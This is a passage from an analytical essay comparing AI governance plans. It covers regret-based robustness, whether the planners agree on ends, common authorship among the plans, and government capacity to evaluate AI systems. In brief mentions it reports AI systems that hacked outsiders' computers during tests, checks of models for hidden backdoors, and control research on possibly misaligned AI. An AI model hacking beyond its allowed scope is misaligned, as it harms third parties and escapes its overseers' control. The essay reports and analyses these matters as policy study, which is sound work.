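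The package also does best on average if the three futures are equally likely, with a mean payoff of about 2.7, against 0 for diffusion and −1.3 for both the halt and the race. But a person who gives more than about 58 per cent probability to very hard alignment, and splits the rest evenly, should expect a higher payoff from the halt than from the package. The minimax rule still favours the package in that case, but only because it doesn't take probabilities into account.

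None of the plans considered a fourth possible future, in which all the official tests have the same hidden flaw. Governments would then certify dangerous systems as safe, and the countries that rely most on the tests would suffer most.

| Choice | Payoff in the fourth future | Regret there | New maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | −10 | 10 | 16 |
| Race | −15 | 15 | 20 |
| Diffusion | 0 | 0 | 18 |
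| Shared package | −20 | 20 | 20 |

The package's maximum regret rises from 7 to 20, and the halt now has the lowest, at 16, although the first three futures have not changed. A policy is robust only relative to the futures that were listed, and agreement among the planners cannot show that the list is complete, since they may all have missed the same thing.

A supporter of the package could reasonably answer that the rule gives a far-fetched future as much influence as a likely one. If the original three futures are still equally likely, the package has the highest average payoff as long as the fourth has a probability below about 12 per cent. This defence is fair, but it reopens the dispute over probabilities that the minimax rule was supposed to avoid.

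The example also leaves out the main advantage Winter and Bullock claim for their programme, which is that the government can build capacity first and choose a plan after learning more. In the example, the government chooses only once. Allowing for a later choice would make the package worth more than its row in the table shows, provided the government learns which future it is in while it still has time to change course.

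### A robust policy can be more ambitious than a compromise

Robust policies are not always moderate, even though the shared package lies between the rival plans. Climate research provides an example. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models from published research, with different assumptions about economic and population growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. They worked out the best emissions policy for each model, assuming that model was true. They then tested every policy in every model, 10,000 combinations in all, and calculated the regret.

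The policy with the smallest maximum regret, called the robust policy here, stops net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80 per cent of the candidate policies take longer. A compromise policy, the one that does best on average when all the models count equally, reaches net zero nearly thirty years after the robust policy. Under the robust policy, expected peak warming stays between 1.8 and 2.6°C in all 100 worlds. Across all the policies, it goes as high as 5°C.

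The robust policy is strict because emitting too much carbon causes far more regret than emitting too little. When a policy emits about 500 billion tonnes more than would have been best, the average regret is about four times as large as when it emits 500 billion tonnes too little, and the maximum regret is about fifteen times as large. The worst cases are worlds in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth. The policy that Rennels and colleagues found to have the lowest average regret also reaches zero emissions in 2050, so the result does not depend only on guarding against the worst case.

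The study acknowledges that it omits climate tipping points, models the cost of cutting emissions in little detail and does not let policies change as people learn. Its lists of worlds and policies are finite, like those in the invented example.

For AI, the study suggests that the robust choice depends on which mistake would be worse. If doing too little about superintelligence could end in extinction and doing too much would only delay its benefits, a robust policy might be much stricter than anything the rival plans share. Winter and Bullock doubt that the mistakes are so unequal, because advanced AI might also prevent catastrophes and because bad regulation tends to last. Climate researchers could calculate how unequal the mistakes were from published models of damage, but AI policy has no comparable models, so the claim that the shared package is robust rests on judgement.

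### "Low-regret" recommendations that others dispute

The IFP list itself contains measures that some supporters of the other plans would regret. Two of its 23 recommendations would tighten export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. In their post on Noahpinion, the authors estimate that American companies have about ten times as much computing power as Chinese companies and a lead of about eight months. Tighter controls could increase the computing advantage to more than a hundredfold. The authors think that these controls, combined with better protection against theft and copying and faster construction at home, could extend the lead to more than two years.

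Washington itself has not followed this consistently, since it has approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China. The controls also partly conflict with the institute's own criteria. Chinese hospitals and laboratories automating AI research both need chips, so a ban on sales affects more than dangerous development and slows the spread of AI in China. The authors reply that chips are scarce, so each one sold to China is one fewer for American users, and that better location checks would allow more exports to allies. This answers the worry about diffusion in America and allied countries, but it would not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who generally prefer resilience to restrictions.

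Two more recommendations would speed up the construction of power supplies and data centres, but many Americans want it slowed. The Noahpinion post reports that a supermajority in a Gallup poll opposed an AI data centre in their area, that fourteen states were considering moratoriums and that New York had paused permits for the largest new sites. One suggestion is to create special zones for communities that choose to host data centres in return for guaranteed benefits.

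Local benefits would not settle the disagreement with the halt plans. A building boom would give the draft treaty's inspectors more chips to find and control, and the added computing power could bring automated AI R&D sooner. The institute's criterion on costs does not cover this problem, because it applies only to how a measure performs if the danger never comes. New power lines and data centres do very well in that case, but they could cause the most regret if the danger is real. The institute expects the longer American lead to compensate by providing more time. That time is useful only if someone uses it to work on safety, and the authors say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its downsides.

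## The view that the plans agree on means but not on ends

Some supporters of a longer American lead over China want time for safety research, while others simply want to win. On a second interpretation of the overlap between the plans, many shared measures are like this. Each group supports a measure because it expects to use it for its own purpose, and the agreement lasts until someone has to choose between those purposes.

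### Agreement without a shared reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in a 1995 article, called this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a rule without agreeing on the theory behind it. In one of his examples, people agree to protect endangered species for different reasons. Some think humans have duties to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and some hope rare species will yield medicines. Sunstein thought courts and legislatures depend on such agreements, because a society that had to resolve its deepest disagreements first would decide very little.

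The philosopher John Rawls described a more demanding kind of agreement, an overlapping consensus, in which citizens with different religions and philosophies endorse the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. Such a consensus would survive a shift in power, unlike what Rawls called a modus vivendi, a truce that suits both sides only while neither can win. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants sometimes tolerated each other on those terms, and either side would have ended toleration once it was strong enough.

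The economist Bruce Yandle was more interested in who gains. His 1983 phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" refers to two groups that supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Yandle argued that regulation lasts when it has both kinds of supporter, one that justifies it in public and one that profits from it. By the same logic, an established AI developer that could easily afford a licence might join people who fear superintelligence in asking for licensing.

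Both patterns already exist in AI politics. Attack of the Fanboy reports that a council of Christian leaders, a national teachers' union and a group of progressive Democrats all helped draft a declaration on AI. SpaceWar reports that the coalition's demands include labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI systems and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. A pastor and a union official can both want those labels without agreeing on what a good society looks like. The opposition to SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, was closer to Yandle's pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that some opponents were companies protecting their interests, while many others were scholars and advocates of progress who thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority.

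### Three kinds of agreement on a measure

People sometimes want the same measure for different reasons. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both camps want companies to disclose capabilities and safety incidents quickly. The *AI 2027* camp fears sudden gains made in secret, while Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that such gains will come, want better evidence of how AI fails in use. One disclosure law could serve both camps without their having to settle that disagreement first.

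Other measures are shared in name only. Narayanan and Kapoor propose extra research money for questions that matter if AI is a normal technology, and they present this as a healthy compromise. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees that it is a compromise. It estimates that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness already outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at the main AI conferences, so the extra money would go to the side that already has far more. Both camps also recommend international cooperation, but the AI Futures Project includes a treaty to slow development, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor reject efforts to limit who can obtain powerful AI.

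The third kind of agreement lasts only until the measure is used. Suppose an official test shows that a new model can do most of the work of an AI researcher. Supporters of a halt would see the result as a reason to stop, while supporters of a race would see it as a reason to go faster, before China builds the same thing. Yet both wanted the test, and they could have worked together for years on the laboratory that ran it. The same problem arises with advice to politicians. Marsh wants Congress to understand AGI so that it will avoid a race, but members who came to believe that superintelligence was close might decide to race harder.

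### Measures whose effect can reverse

A sign reversal occurs when a measure helps under one plan's assumptions and does harm under another's. If u(m, s) is the payoff in future s with measure m in place, and u(0, s) is the payoff without it, the effect of the measure is

Δ(m, s) = u(m, s) − u(0, s).

The sign reverses if Δ is positive in one future and negative in another. A reversal is worse than a measure proving useless, the risk Winter and Bullock accept by being willing to waste most of the money.

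In his guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh sorts American policies by how sure he is about whether they would help or harm. He is fully confident in only a few, including a joint select committee of Congress on AGI and a chip registry. The committee would sit for about two years, hold hearings and summon the heads of AI companies. He would pair the registry with a plan to refit data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones. Companies would keep most of their revenue after the refit, so they would have less reason to fight a deal than if inspectors unplugged their chips. Marsh thinks that measures to keep a deal possible do little harm under any of Plans A to D.

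He is unsure about five other policies:

| Policy | How it might help | How it might backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres secure against state attackers | Far less theft of weights | Outsiders see less of AI progress |
| Preparing to sabotage rival data centres | A larger lead to bargain with | China hardens its sites or attacks first |
| Export controls on AI chips | Less compute for China | More smuggling and a stronger Chinese chip industry |
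| Export controls on chipmaking equipment | Delays China's own chip production | May speed up China's equipment industry in the long run |
| A "Manhattan Project for AI" | Less racing between American companies | Concentrated power, or poor management |

Much of Marsh's doubt concerns bargaining. Each country compares a deal with its best alternative, which is to keep racing. A measure that strengthens the American position makes racing more attractive to the United States and less attractive to China. Whether this makes a deal more likely depends on which government is reluctant.

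Suppose, with invented numbers, a deal on fixed terms is worth 5 to each country, and a measure shifts 1.5 points of the value of racing from China to the United States. If racing is initially worth 3 to the United States and 6 to China, China refuses the deal without the measure. With it, racing is worth 4.5 to each, and both accept. But if racing is initially worth 4 to the United States and 3 to China, both accept without the measure. With it, racing is worth 5.5 to the United States, which then refuses.

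Marsh wants a verified slowdown in both cases. He is unsure what the policies would do, and better knowledge of the two governments' intentions could reduce that doubt. If two people disagree about a measure because one wants superintelligence soon and the other doesn't want it for decades, better forecasts of the measure's effects won't settle the dispute. The second reading is right about that kind of dispute, but it overstates the division between the plans if it counts every sign reversal as a conflict of ends.

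The line between trusted and doubtful measures is also somewhat unclear. Marsh admits that bringing more AI experts into the federal government could lead to bad regulation or help the executive seize control of the industry. He considers this a minor drawback because he thinks the United States is fairly resistant to coups and that company leaders acting in secret are the greater danger. A reader with less faith in American institutions could reasonably consider the policy doubtful.

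### The argument against a middle ground

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same idea to the whole debate about superintelligence. Restricting access to powerful AI might contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the market and so worsen the ordinary risks that concern them more. Promoting open models, which anyone can download and run, would spread power and strengthen society's defences, but it might release something nobody could control. They therefore think compromise is unlikely to work. They also refuse to weigh the two futures by probability, because estimates of AI risk rest on personal judgement and often differ by orders of magnitude.

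In a later post on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why people who look for a position halfway between their essay and *AI 2027* have trouble finding one. Each view is a coherent account of how technology changes society, and a mixture of the two risks contradicting itself. For example, a government that banned large training runs for fear of superintelligence, while subsidising open models because it expected slow change, would be spreading the technology it was trying to contain. They therefore accept that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about nearly everything.

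This is an argument against splitting the difference, and it leaves most of the shared measures alone. Narayanan and Kapoor divide policies for resilience into four groups and hope for wide agreement on three of them:

- protecting institutions such as the free press and fair labour markets
- building capacity, for instance through research, transparency and expertise in government
- direct safeguards, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers

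The remaining group of measures, which includes open models and competition between regulators, helps only if AI is a normal technology. They would pursue these measures cautiously for now and prepare to change course. In their newsletter they say common ground in policy is more important than agreement in beliefs. They argue that if governments can't manage even the easy measures, there is little hope for the radical ones.

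The AI Futures Project considers Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies", but it disputes their main example. It doesn't propose to ban open models while leaving companies alone, and it expects companies' models to become dangerous long before open ones do. It thinks rules for companies, or a treaty between the United States and China, would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment. It also doubts that wide distribution makes a society more adaptable. It points out that a government could suddenly tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

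The first part of this reply depends on open models continuing to lag behind closed ones. It also does little to defend the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which limits the training of both open and closed models. The reversal that Narayanan and Kapoor describe still applies to the treaty, and a government would have to decide which future it faced.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer another test, which is close to Rawls's. They write that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Reporting rules would probably pass and a ban on training would not, at least until more people shared the fear behind it. The AI Futures Project asks in reply whether the action against bias and discrimination that Narayanan and Kapoor favour could meet the same standard. Few laws could pass if one reasonable objector were enough to rule them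 out, so the test seems more useful for ranking measures than for excluding them.

### Plan A and a halt

The AI Futures Project's Plan A and a full halt both need an agreement between Washington and Beijing, a record of where the chips are, and monitored data centres. The measures are so similar that some critics doubt whether the two sides want different things.

Their stated aims are close. Scher and colleagues would stop dangerous advances only until development can proceed without the risks. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers behind Plan A think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Even the year 2040 is flexible. According to Astral Codex Ten, if AI systems that had earned people's trust said they needed until 2100 to be sure of alignment, people should give them that long.

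The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. Soares doubts that it would work as written, because he expects people working with AI on alignment to reach wrong answers and proceed. But he thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown. In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the plan's authors conceded that a shutdown is a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A."

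The plans still differ mostly in their predictions, above all about how long an agreement would hold and how much AI could help with alignment in the meantime. One participant in the discussion would use the decades of a long halt to raise human intelligence. An author replied that this could hardly reach most people within 30 years, even if everything else went well.

Others object that chips would accumulate under Plan A. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates while filling the city with wooden buildings. The two governments would hold back software while companies kept adding hardware, so if the deal failed, AI could improve much faster than it would have without a deal. One contributor to the scenario, from the nonprofit Lightcone, prefers to limit the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, which might gain 15 to 30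 years.

Evidence could settle some of these questions, but probably not before the governments have to act. In Plan A, they raise the ceiling on capabilities in the early 2030s. By then, inspectors, registries and monitored data centres would serve both camps equally well, but one camp would want to raise the ceiling and the other to hold it. Two groups that both want safe superintelligence could stop cooperating over that decision as easily as two groups with opposite aims.

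### How long such agreements last

Partners with different ends can still cooperate for a long time. START and its successor, New START, together lasted for decades between rivals. The nuclear agreement with Iran, which Astral Codex Ten cites as the opposite case, barely lasted two years. Rawls thought a truce can also become more stable, because people who live under a fair rule may come to value it for its own sake.

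Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for agreement on ends. They propose that benefiting from AI requires a society in which people living alongside AI keep meaningful control over their lives, and a security order that keeps competing powers stable enough to build that society. Most of the planners could probably accept both. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would look for stability in deterrence, and Scher and colleagues in inspections, so agreement on these ends doesn't settle much about what to build.

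One way to tell whether an agreement will break, based on Rawls's contrast, is to ask what each party would do if it were winning. An American official who supports chip monitoring only because China might catch up has no reason to keep it once the American lead is secure, while an official who fears losing control of AI would still want it.

It also matters whether the parties have written down what happens after a bad result. The Institute for Progress's proposed thresholds would make them discuss this early, and parties that can agree on how to respond to a crossed threshold have already dealt with much of their disagreement. If they fund the tests but keep postponing the discussion, they probably expect to disagree.

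The order of the steps can matter too. If one side gets its data centres or its export controls while the other is still waiting for negotiations, the first side may lose interest in the remaining steps. Marsh's suggested opening deal avoids this, because both countries would open their large data centres to checks at the same time and neither would have to limit its research. The first cap on training would strain the deal, because the leading country would give up more.

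## The view that the overlap comes from common authorship and origins

On a third interpretation, the plans overlap because their authors read the same papers, comment on each other's drafts and sometimes write together. Eight plans that recommend the same measure would then amount to far fewer than eight separate opinions in its favour. Planners who influence each other can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that a measure is sound.

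### Why independence matters

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority of jurors in a yes-or-no case is more likely to be right than a single juror if each juror has the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and the jurors err independently. The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. With p = 0.6, the majority on a jury of seven is right about 71 per cent of the time, and the majority on a jury of 101 about 98 per cent.

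The theorem fails without independence. If six of the seven jurors copy the other one, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, as often as that juror would be alone.

Most real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose n people each estimate a quantity, their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error of the group's average then has the variance

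σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of m independent estimates would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of witnesses:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the errors of the eight plans correlate at 0.6, the plans count as only 8/5.2, or about 1.5, independent plans. At a correlation of 0.2, they would count as 3.3. At 0.6, a hundred more plans of the same kind would raise that number by only about 0.1, while one plan with unrelated errors would raise it by 1.

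The figure of 0.6 for ρ is an assumption. Measuring ρ would require a long record of recommendations by the same planners with known results, and governments have barely tried most of these measures. The overlap can't be used to estimate ρ either, because ρ describes the planners' errors, and eight planners who each worked out the right answer alone would also agree. The formula was made for numerical estimates, so it gives only a rough idea of how much eight sets of recommendations are worth.

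### Documented links between the plans

The *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a forum discussion, lists six authors for *AI 2040*: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Several have links to other plans.

| Plan | Documented links to the other plans or their authors |
|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, draft treaty | Thanks Kokotajlo and Larsen for comments; cites work by Amodei, ControlAI, Hendrycks, Lifland and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress |
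| ControlAI, *A Narrow Path* | The draft treaty cites ControlAI's collection of expert opinion |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | Two authors commented on the draft treaty; three wrote the *Common Ground* essay with Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, praised the Institute for Progress's list |
| Institute for Progress, pacing report | The institute had sent the White House proposals for its plan; the draft treaty cites Fist on chips |
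| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy* | The draft treaty cites it, and also a statement from Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety |
| White House, *America's AI Action Plan* | Invited proposals, including the institute's |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* | The authors later wrote the *Common Ground* essay with three authors of *AI 2040* |

The draft treaty has the most links, partly because it is a research paper that lists its sources and thanks its readers. Its acknowledgements say that the people thanked do not necessarily endorse it.

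As evidence that experts fear a catastrophe, Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that things go catastrophically wrong, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and ControlAI's collection of opinions. Anyone who treats their treaty and the plans of Amodei, Hendrycks and ControlAI as four separate warnings therefore counts some of the same judgements twice. Scher and colleagues also take their dates for the automation of AI research from forecasts by Lifland and others.

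But authors can share a source and disagree about it. Greenblatt, whom Zvi identifies as chief scientist of Redwood Research, works on AI control, which means getting useful work out of AI systems that may be misaligned. *AI 2040* depends on control in the 2030s. Scher and colleagues also cite Greenblatt's research, but think the approach will probably fail.

The link between the White House and the Institute for Progress is harder to judge. In February 2025 the White House science office and a partner agency asked the public for ideas for the Action Plan. IFP (2025) responded with proposals in six areas, including tests of AI models for national security, easier construction of data centres and better enforcement of export controls. The plan published in July covers all three. The institute also stated in its response that the government could reuse the contents "without attribution", so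 officials could have borrowed from it without credit. This permission doesn't show that they did, since they could have taken such common ideas from other responses or from their own staff.

A plan's author list can also leave out people who shaped it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, disclosed that some of his writing went into *AI 2040*, although he isn't a named author. He also recommended grants to organisations that are developing the verification technology the plan needs. These recommendations link the plan to the funding of one of its measures, but they don't show that any two plans have the same funder.

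Career histories, such as Kokotajlo's former job at OpenAI and the AI policy fellowship mentioned in Dean's biography for *AI 2027*, reveal little about how *AI 2040* relates to the other plans.

Many of these ties are to be expected in a small field, where anyone qualified to review a plan probably knows its authors. Writers from the Institute for Progress say on Noahpinion that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technology for verifying AI agreements. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, which proposed a treaty on training runs, guessed that 20 to 30 people should work on the idea and treated that as a large share of the AI governance field.

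The White House plan and *AI as Normal Technology* have the fewest ties that could have influenced their contents. Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in April 2025, three months before the workshop that led to their collaboration with the AI Futures Project. That collaboration might have influenced *AI 2040* a year later, but not the essay. *A Narrow Path* is the oldest plan, so it could not have borrowed from the others.

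Support from both the White House and Narayanan and Kapoor therefore counts for more than support from two closely linked plans. Both endorse evaluation capacity and emergency preparedness without conditions, and both support alignment research in part. They disagree about compute tracking, and neither fully endorses weight security. The institute asked the White House for evaluation capacity, so their agreement on it is somewhat less independent. Emergency preparedness was not among the six areas in the institute's response, so on this evidence it has the most independent support of the six measures.

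### Chip tracking and weight security in 2023

Most of the shared measures are older than the plans. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) came out in April 2023, eighteen months before *A Narrow Path*. It lists policies that Muehlhauser thought would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. He worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and was an unpaid member of Anthropic's board, but he wrote the list in a personal capacity. It includes five of the six shared measures in some form: independent testing, chip tracking, protection of models from theft, money for alignment research, and ways to shut down large computing clusters in an emergency. It also includes incident reporting, which is part of the sixth, but not whistleblower protection.

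Muehlhauser wanted the government to track the most advanced chips and to license large clusters of them. Otherwise a developer could escape every other rule on compute by using undeclared chips. Marsh gives nearly the same reason for a chip registry. The idea is older than Muehlhauser's list, and he wrote that none of his twelve proposals was original. A month earlier, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit had published *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a design for verifying limits on AI training. It included monitoring the chip supply chain so that nobody could secretly collect enough chips for a forbidden training run.

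Muehlhauser's list also included unusually strict security for the most capable models, covering computers, buildings and staff, and starting while a model was still in training. The aim was to stop dangerous models from spreading, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes protecting weights for the same reason. RAND later defined a scale of five security levels for this kind of protection, and Marsh uses the highest, SL-5, to describe data centres that could resist state attackers. Writers who adopt the scale also adopt RAND's judgement of what such attackers can do, so they would share any error in it.

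The later plans include measures that Muehlhauser left off his list. He wanted export controls on the most capable AI models, but he left out controls on chips and chipmaking equipment because he thought they had both advantages and drawbacks. He also left out new international agreements because he had seen no proposal he expected to be both feasible and effective. He leaned slightly against subsidies for American chip factories, which might speed up AI. Yet the White House plan relies on export controls for chips, and both *AI 2040* and the draft treaty are built around an international agreement. A common origin therefore explains the shared measures much better than the plans as a whole.

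Muehlhauser warned that none of his ideas had been scrutinized enough and that many could do more harm than good. Later planners who repeated them did not necessarily scrutinize them further.

### Measures that cost nothing to recommend

Planners with no ties to one another could still recommend many of the same measures, because hardly anyone objects to proposals such as more research on alignment or more expertise in government. A planner who includes them may gain allies, whether or not the measures would achieve much.

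Several authors choose measures partly because they are low-cost or politically realistic. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend their proposals partly because they are "more politically realistic" than stricter rules and would impose "only negligible burdens" on AI companies. In *Import AI 456*, Clark (2026) quotes and agrees with their claim that the cost is modest compared with the possible benefits. The Institute for Progress made low cost one of its five criteria. Low cost and political realism are good reasons to adopt an effective measure, but they are not evidence of its effectiveness.

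By Bayes's rule, each independent plan that includes a measure multiplies the odds that the measure is worthwhile by a/b, where a is the probability that a plan would include it if it were worthwhile and b is the probability that a plan would include it if it were worthless. For a cheap and popular measure, a might be 0.9 and b might be 0.8. Even if all eight plans were independent and included it, the odds would rise only by a factor of (0.9/0.8)⁸, or about 2.6. For a measure that provokes opposition, a might be 0.4 and b only 0.1, so two independent plans that included it would raise the odds by a factor of 16. These probabilities are invented, but each plan adds little evidence for a measure whenever planners would recommend it almost as readily if it were worthless.

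By this reasoning, support for compute tracking should count for more than support for alignment research. Tracking burdens chip owners, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue against it, so a planner who recommends it has to accept some opposition. But some of its main supporters are closely linked. Kokotajlo and Larsen, who helped write *AI 2040*, commented on the draft treaty, which relies partly on Fist's earlier work for the idea that inspectors need physical access to chips. A preference for easy measures doesn't explain the support for tracking very well, and common origins explain it better.

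### Forecasts shared by both camps

Correlated errors are easier to detect in forecasts than in policies, because events can show that a forecast was wrong. The *Common Ground* essay in Asterisk is especially useful because its authors disagree so much about the long-term future. In November 2025 they all expected the world to look basically the same in early 2029. People would still do most jobs, and AI systems would "not be able to independently discover new science". They also expected that AI would not work autonomously for long periods until it could do virtually everything people can.

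One of their forecasts looks accurate so far. They thought AI systems might outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks, including tests of software engineering, by 2027 or 2028. In 2026 the Institute for Progress's authors wrote on Noahpinion that AI was already superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. Narayanan and Kapoor had cautioned in the essay that superhuman scores on such tests would not mean AI could replace software engineers.

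The forecast about autonomy is harder to defend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025 METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Writers at the Institute for Progress give the same doubling time for AI's capabilities in software development, and five months for cybersecurity. METR's trend comes from outside the AI companies, but a model that fails half the time is far from dependable, and a task that takes a person many hours may take a model much less time. The trend shows fast progress but doesn't settle whether the forecast is wrong.

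Mathematics is the hardest case for the forecast about new science. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Outsiders can run these checks, but mathematicians still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the claim in the paper and that the result is new. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Outsiders can't repeat the work to see how much human guidance the model needed.

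The forecast does not come due until 2029, but it has already failed for mathematics if AI found even some of the breakthroughs largely unaided. Authors from both camps would then have underestimated AI together, despite their different theories of how technology changes society. That would be only one correlated error, which is not enough to estimate ρ. The essay is also a biased sample, because its authors published only what they could all accept. A fairer test would use forecasts they made separately.

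The *AI 2027* authors give separate dates for when they think AI is as likely as not to match top humans at virtually everything. When they published their scenario, Kokotajlo's date was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. By November all three had moved later, to 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, which they attribute partly to improvements in their timelines model. If that model is wrong, their dates will probably be wrong in the same direction. Independent forecasters can also shift their dates in the same direction when they see the same events.

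The policies that the two camps share could still be sound even if both camps are wrong about the speed of AI. If AI is improving faster than they expected, prompt disclosure of new capabilities becomes more urgent. The error would do more damage to plans that count on decades of gradual change.

### Objections to the common-origin view

A claim doesn't become false because many people took it from the same source. If Shavit was right in 2023 that hidden chips could defeat a limit on training, he is still right no matter how many planners have repeated the point. The formula for effective witnesses reduces the value of the repetition, but it doesn't weaken the original argument.

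Experts also agree because they have learned the same truths. Doctors who studied from the same textbooks agree that smoking causes lung cancer, and people don't trust them less for it. A critic who objects that two plans have common authors or sources therefore also has to identify a mistake that might have passed from one to the other.

One possible shared blind spot is the importance of chips. The draft treaty, *AI 2040* and much of the Institute for Progress's work on verification assume that dangerous AI will go on needing large numbers of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty may rely too heavily on this assumption, and that other ways of building AI might need far less computation. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have few ties to these authors, make falling training costs a main objection to monitoring data centres. Since both insiders and outsiders have noticed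 this weakness, it is less likely that the planners all missed it because they move in the same circle.

Governments can also test a measure directly. Officials could hide chips and see whether inspectors find them, or hire hackers to try to steal model weights from a secure data centre. Either test would give more evidence about whether the measure works than a ninth plan recommending it.

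## Government capacity to evaluate AI systems

Of the six shared measures, evaluation capacity has the widest support across the four families of plan. A government has this capacity if it can test an AI model, understand the result and pass it to someone who can act on it.

### What the capacity consists of

The first requirement is staff who could earn far more at an AI company. Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis of the Institute for Progress assume a salary of about $195,000 for each technical employee, the top of the ordinary federal scale. Marsh thinks that good candidates will also stay away if managers give them little freedom, and that an agency will reason badly if it hires only people who share the administration's views.

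Testers need access to a model before its release, while a bad result can still affect that release. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, was much better at hacking than earlier models. According to Weinbaum and Tellis, the American agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to it weeks later.

Testers also need secure computers. Taylor (2026) points out in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outsiders' computers during tests. A government laboratory that gives a model hacking tools has to keep the model contained and stop thieves from copying it.

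Good tests measure what a model can do at its best. The score depends partly on the software around the model, so testers try several set-ups. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to learn whether it failed a task or the task was faulty.

Finally, evaluation findings have to reach someone with the power to act on them. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have run its own tests days before. But the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the tests apparently had little influence on it.

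### CAISI and its British counterpart

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most proposals to expand it use the old name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and assesses rivals' models for capabilities and hidden backdoors. It has evaluated models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai.

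Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models with the developers' consent and has no direct regulatory powers. Transformer reports that system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses, and AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

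Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times that total. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) counts only the $10 million from Congress and puts AISI's budget at about eight times as much. The two ratios imply that AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million.

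Weinbaum and Tellis calculated in May 2026 that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks in the White House's AI Action Plan. The institute recommends a staff of 184, who would cost $64 million at about $350,000 each, including overheads. Adding 10 per cent for other overheads, and then 18 per cent for contracts and computing, brings the total to $84 million. The United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget.

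Conservatives also want a larger CAISI. Fortune (2026) reports that the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considers CAISI underfunded, and Noahpinion reports that the institute recommends $50–100 million a year. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, takes a similar view in *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026). The most expensive proposal is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which would give an enlarged CAISI its own high-security computing facilities.

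| Budget or proposal | Per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
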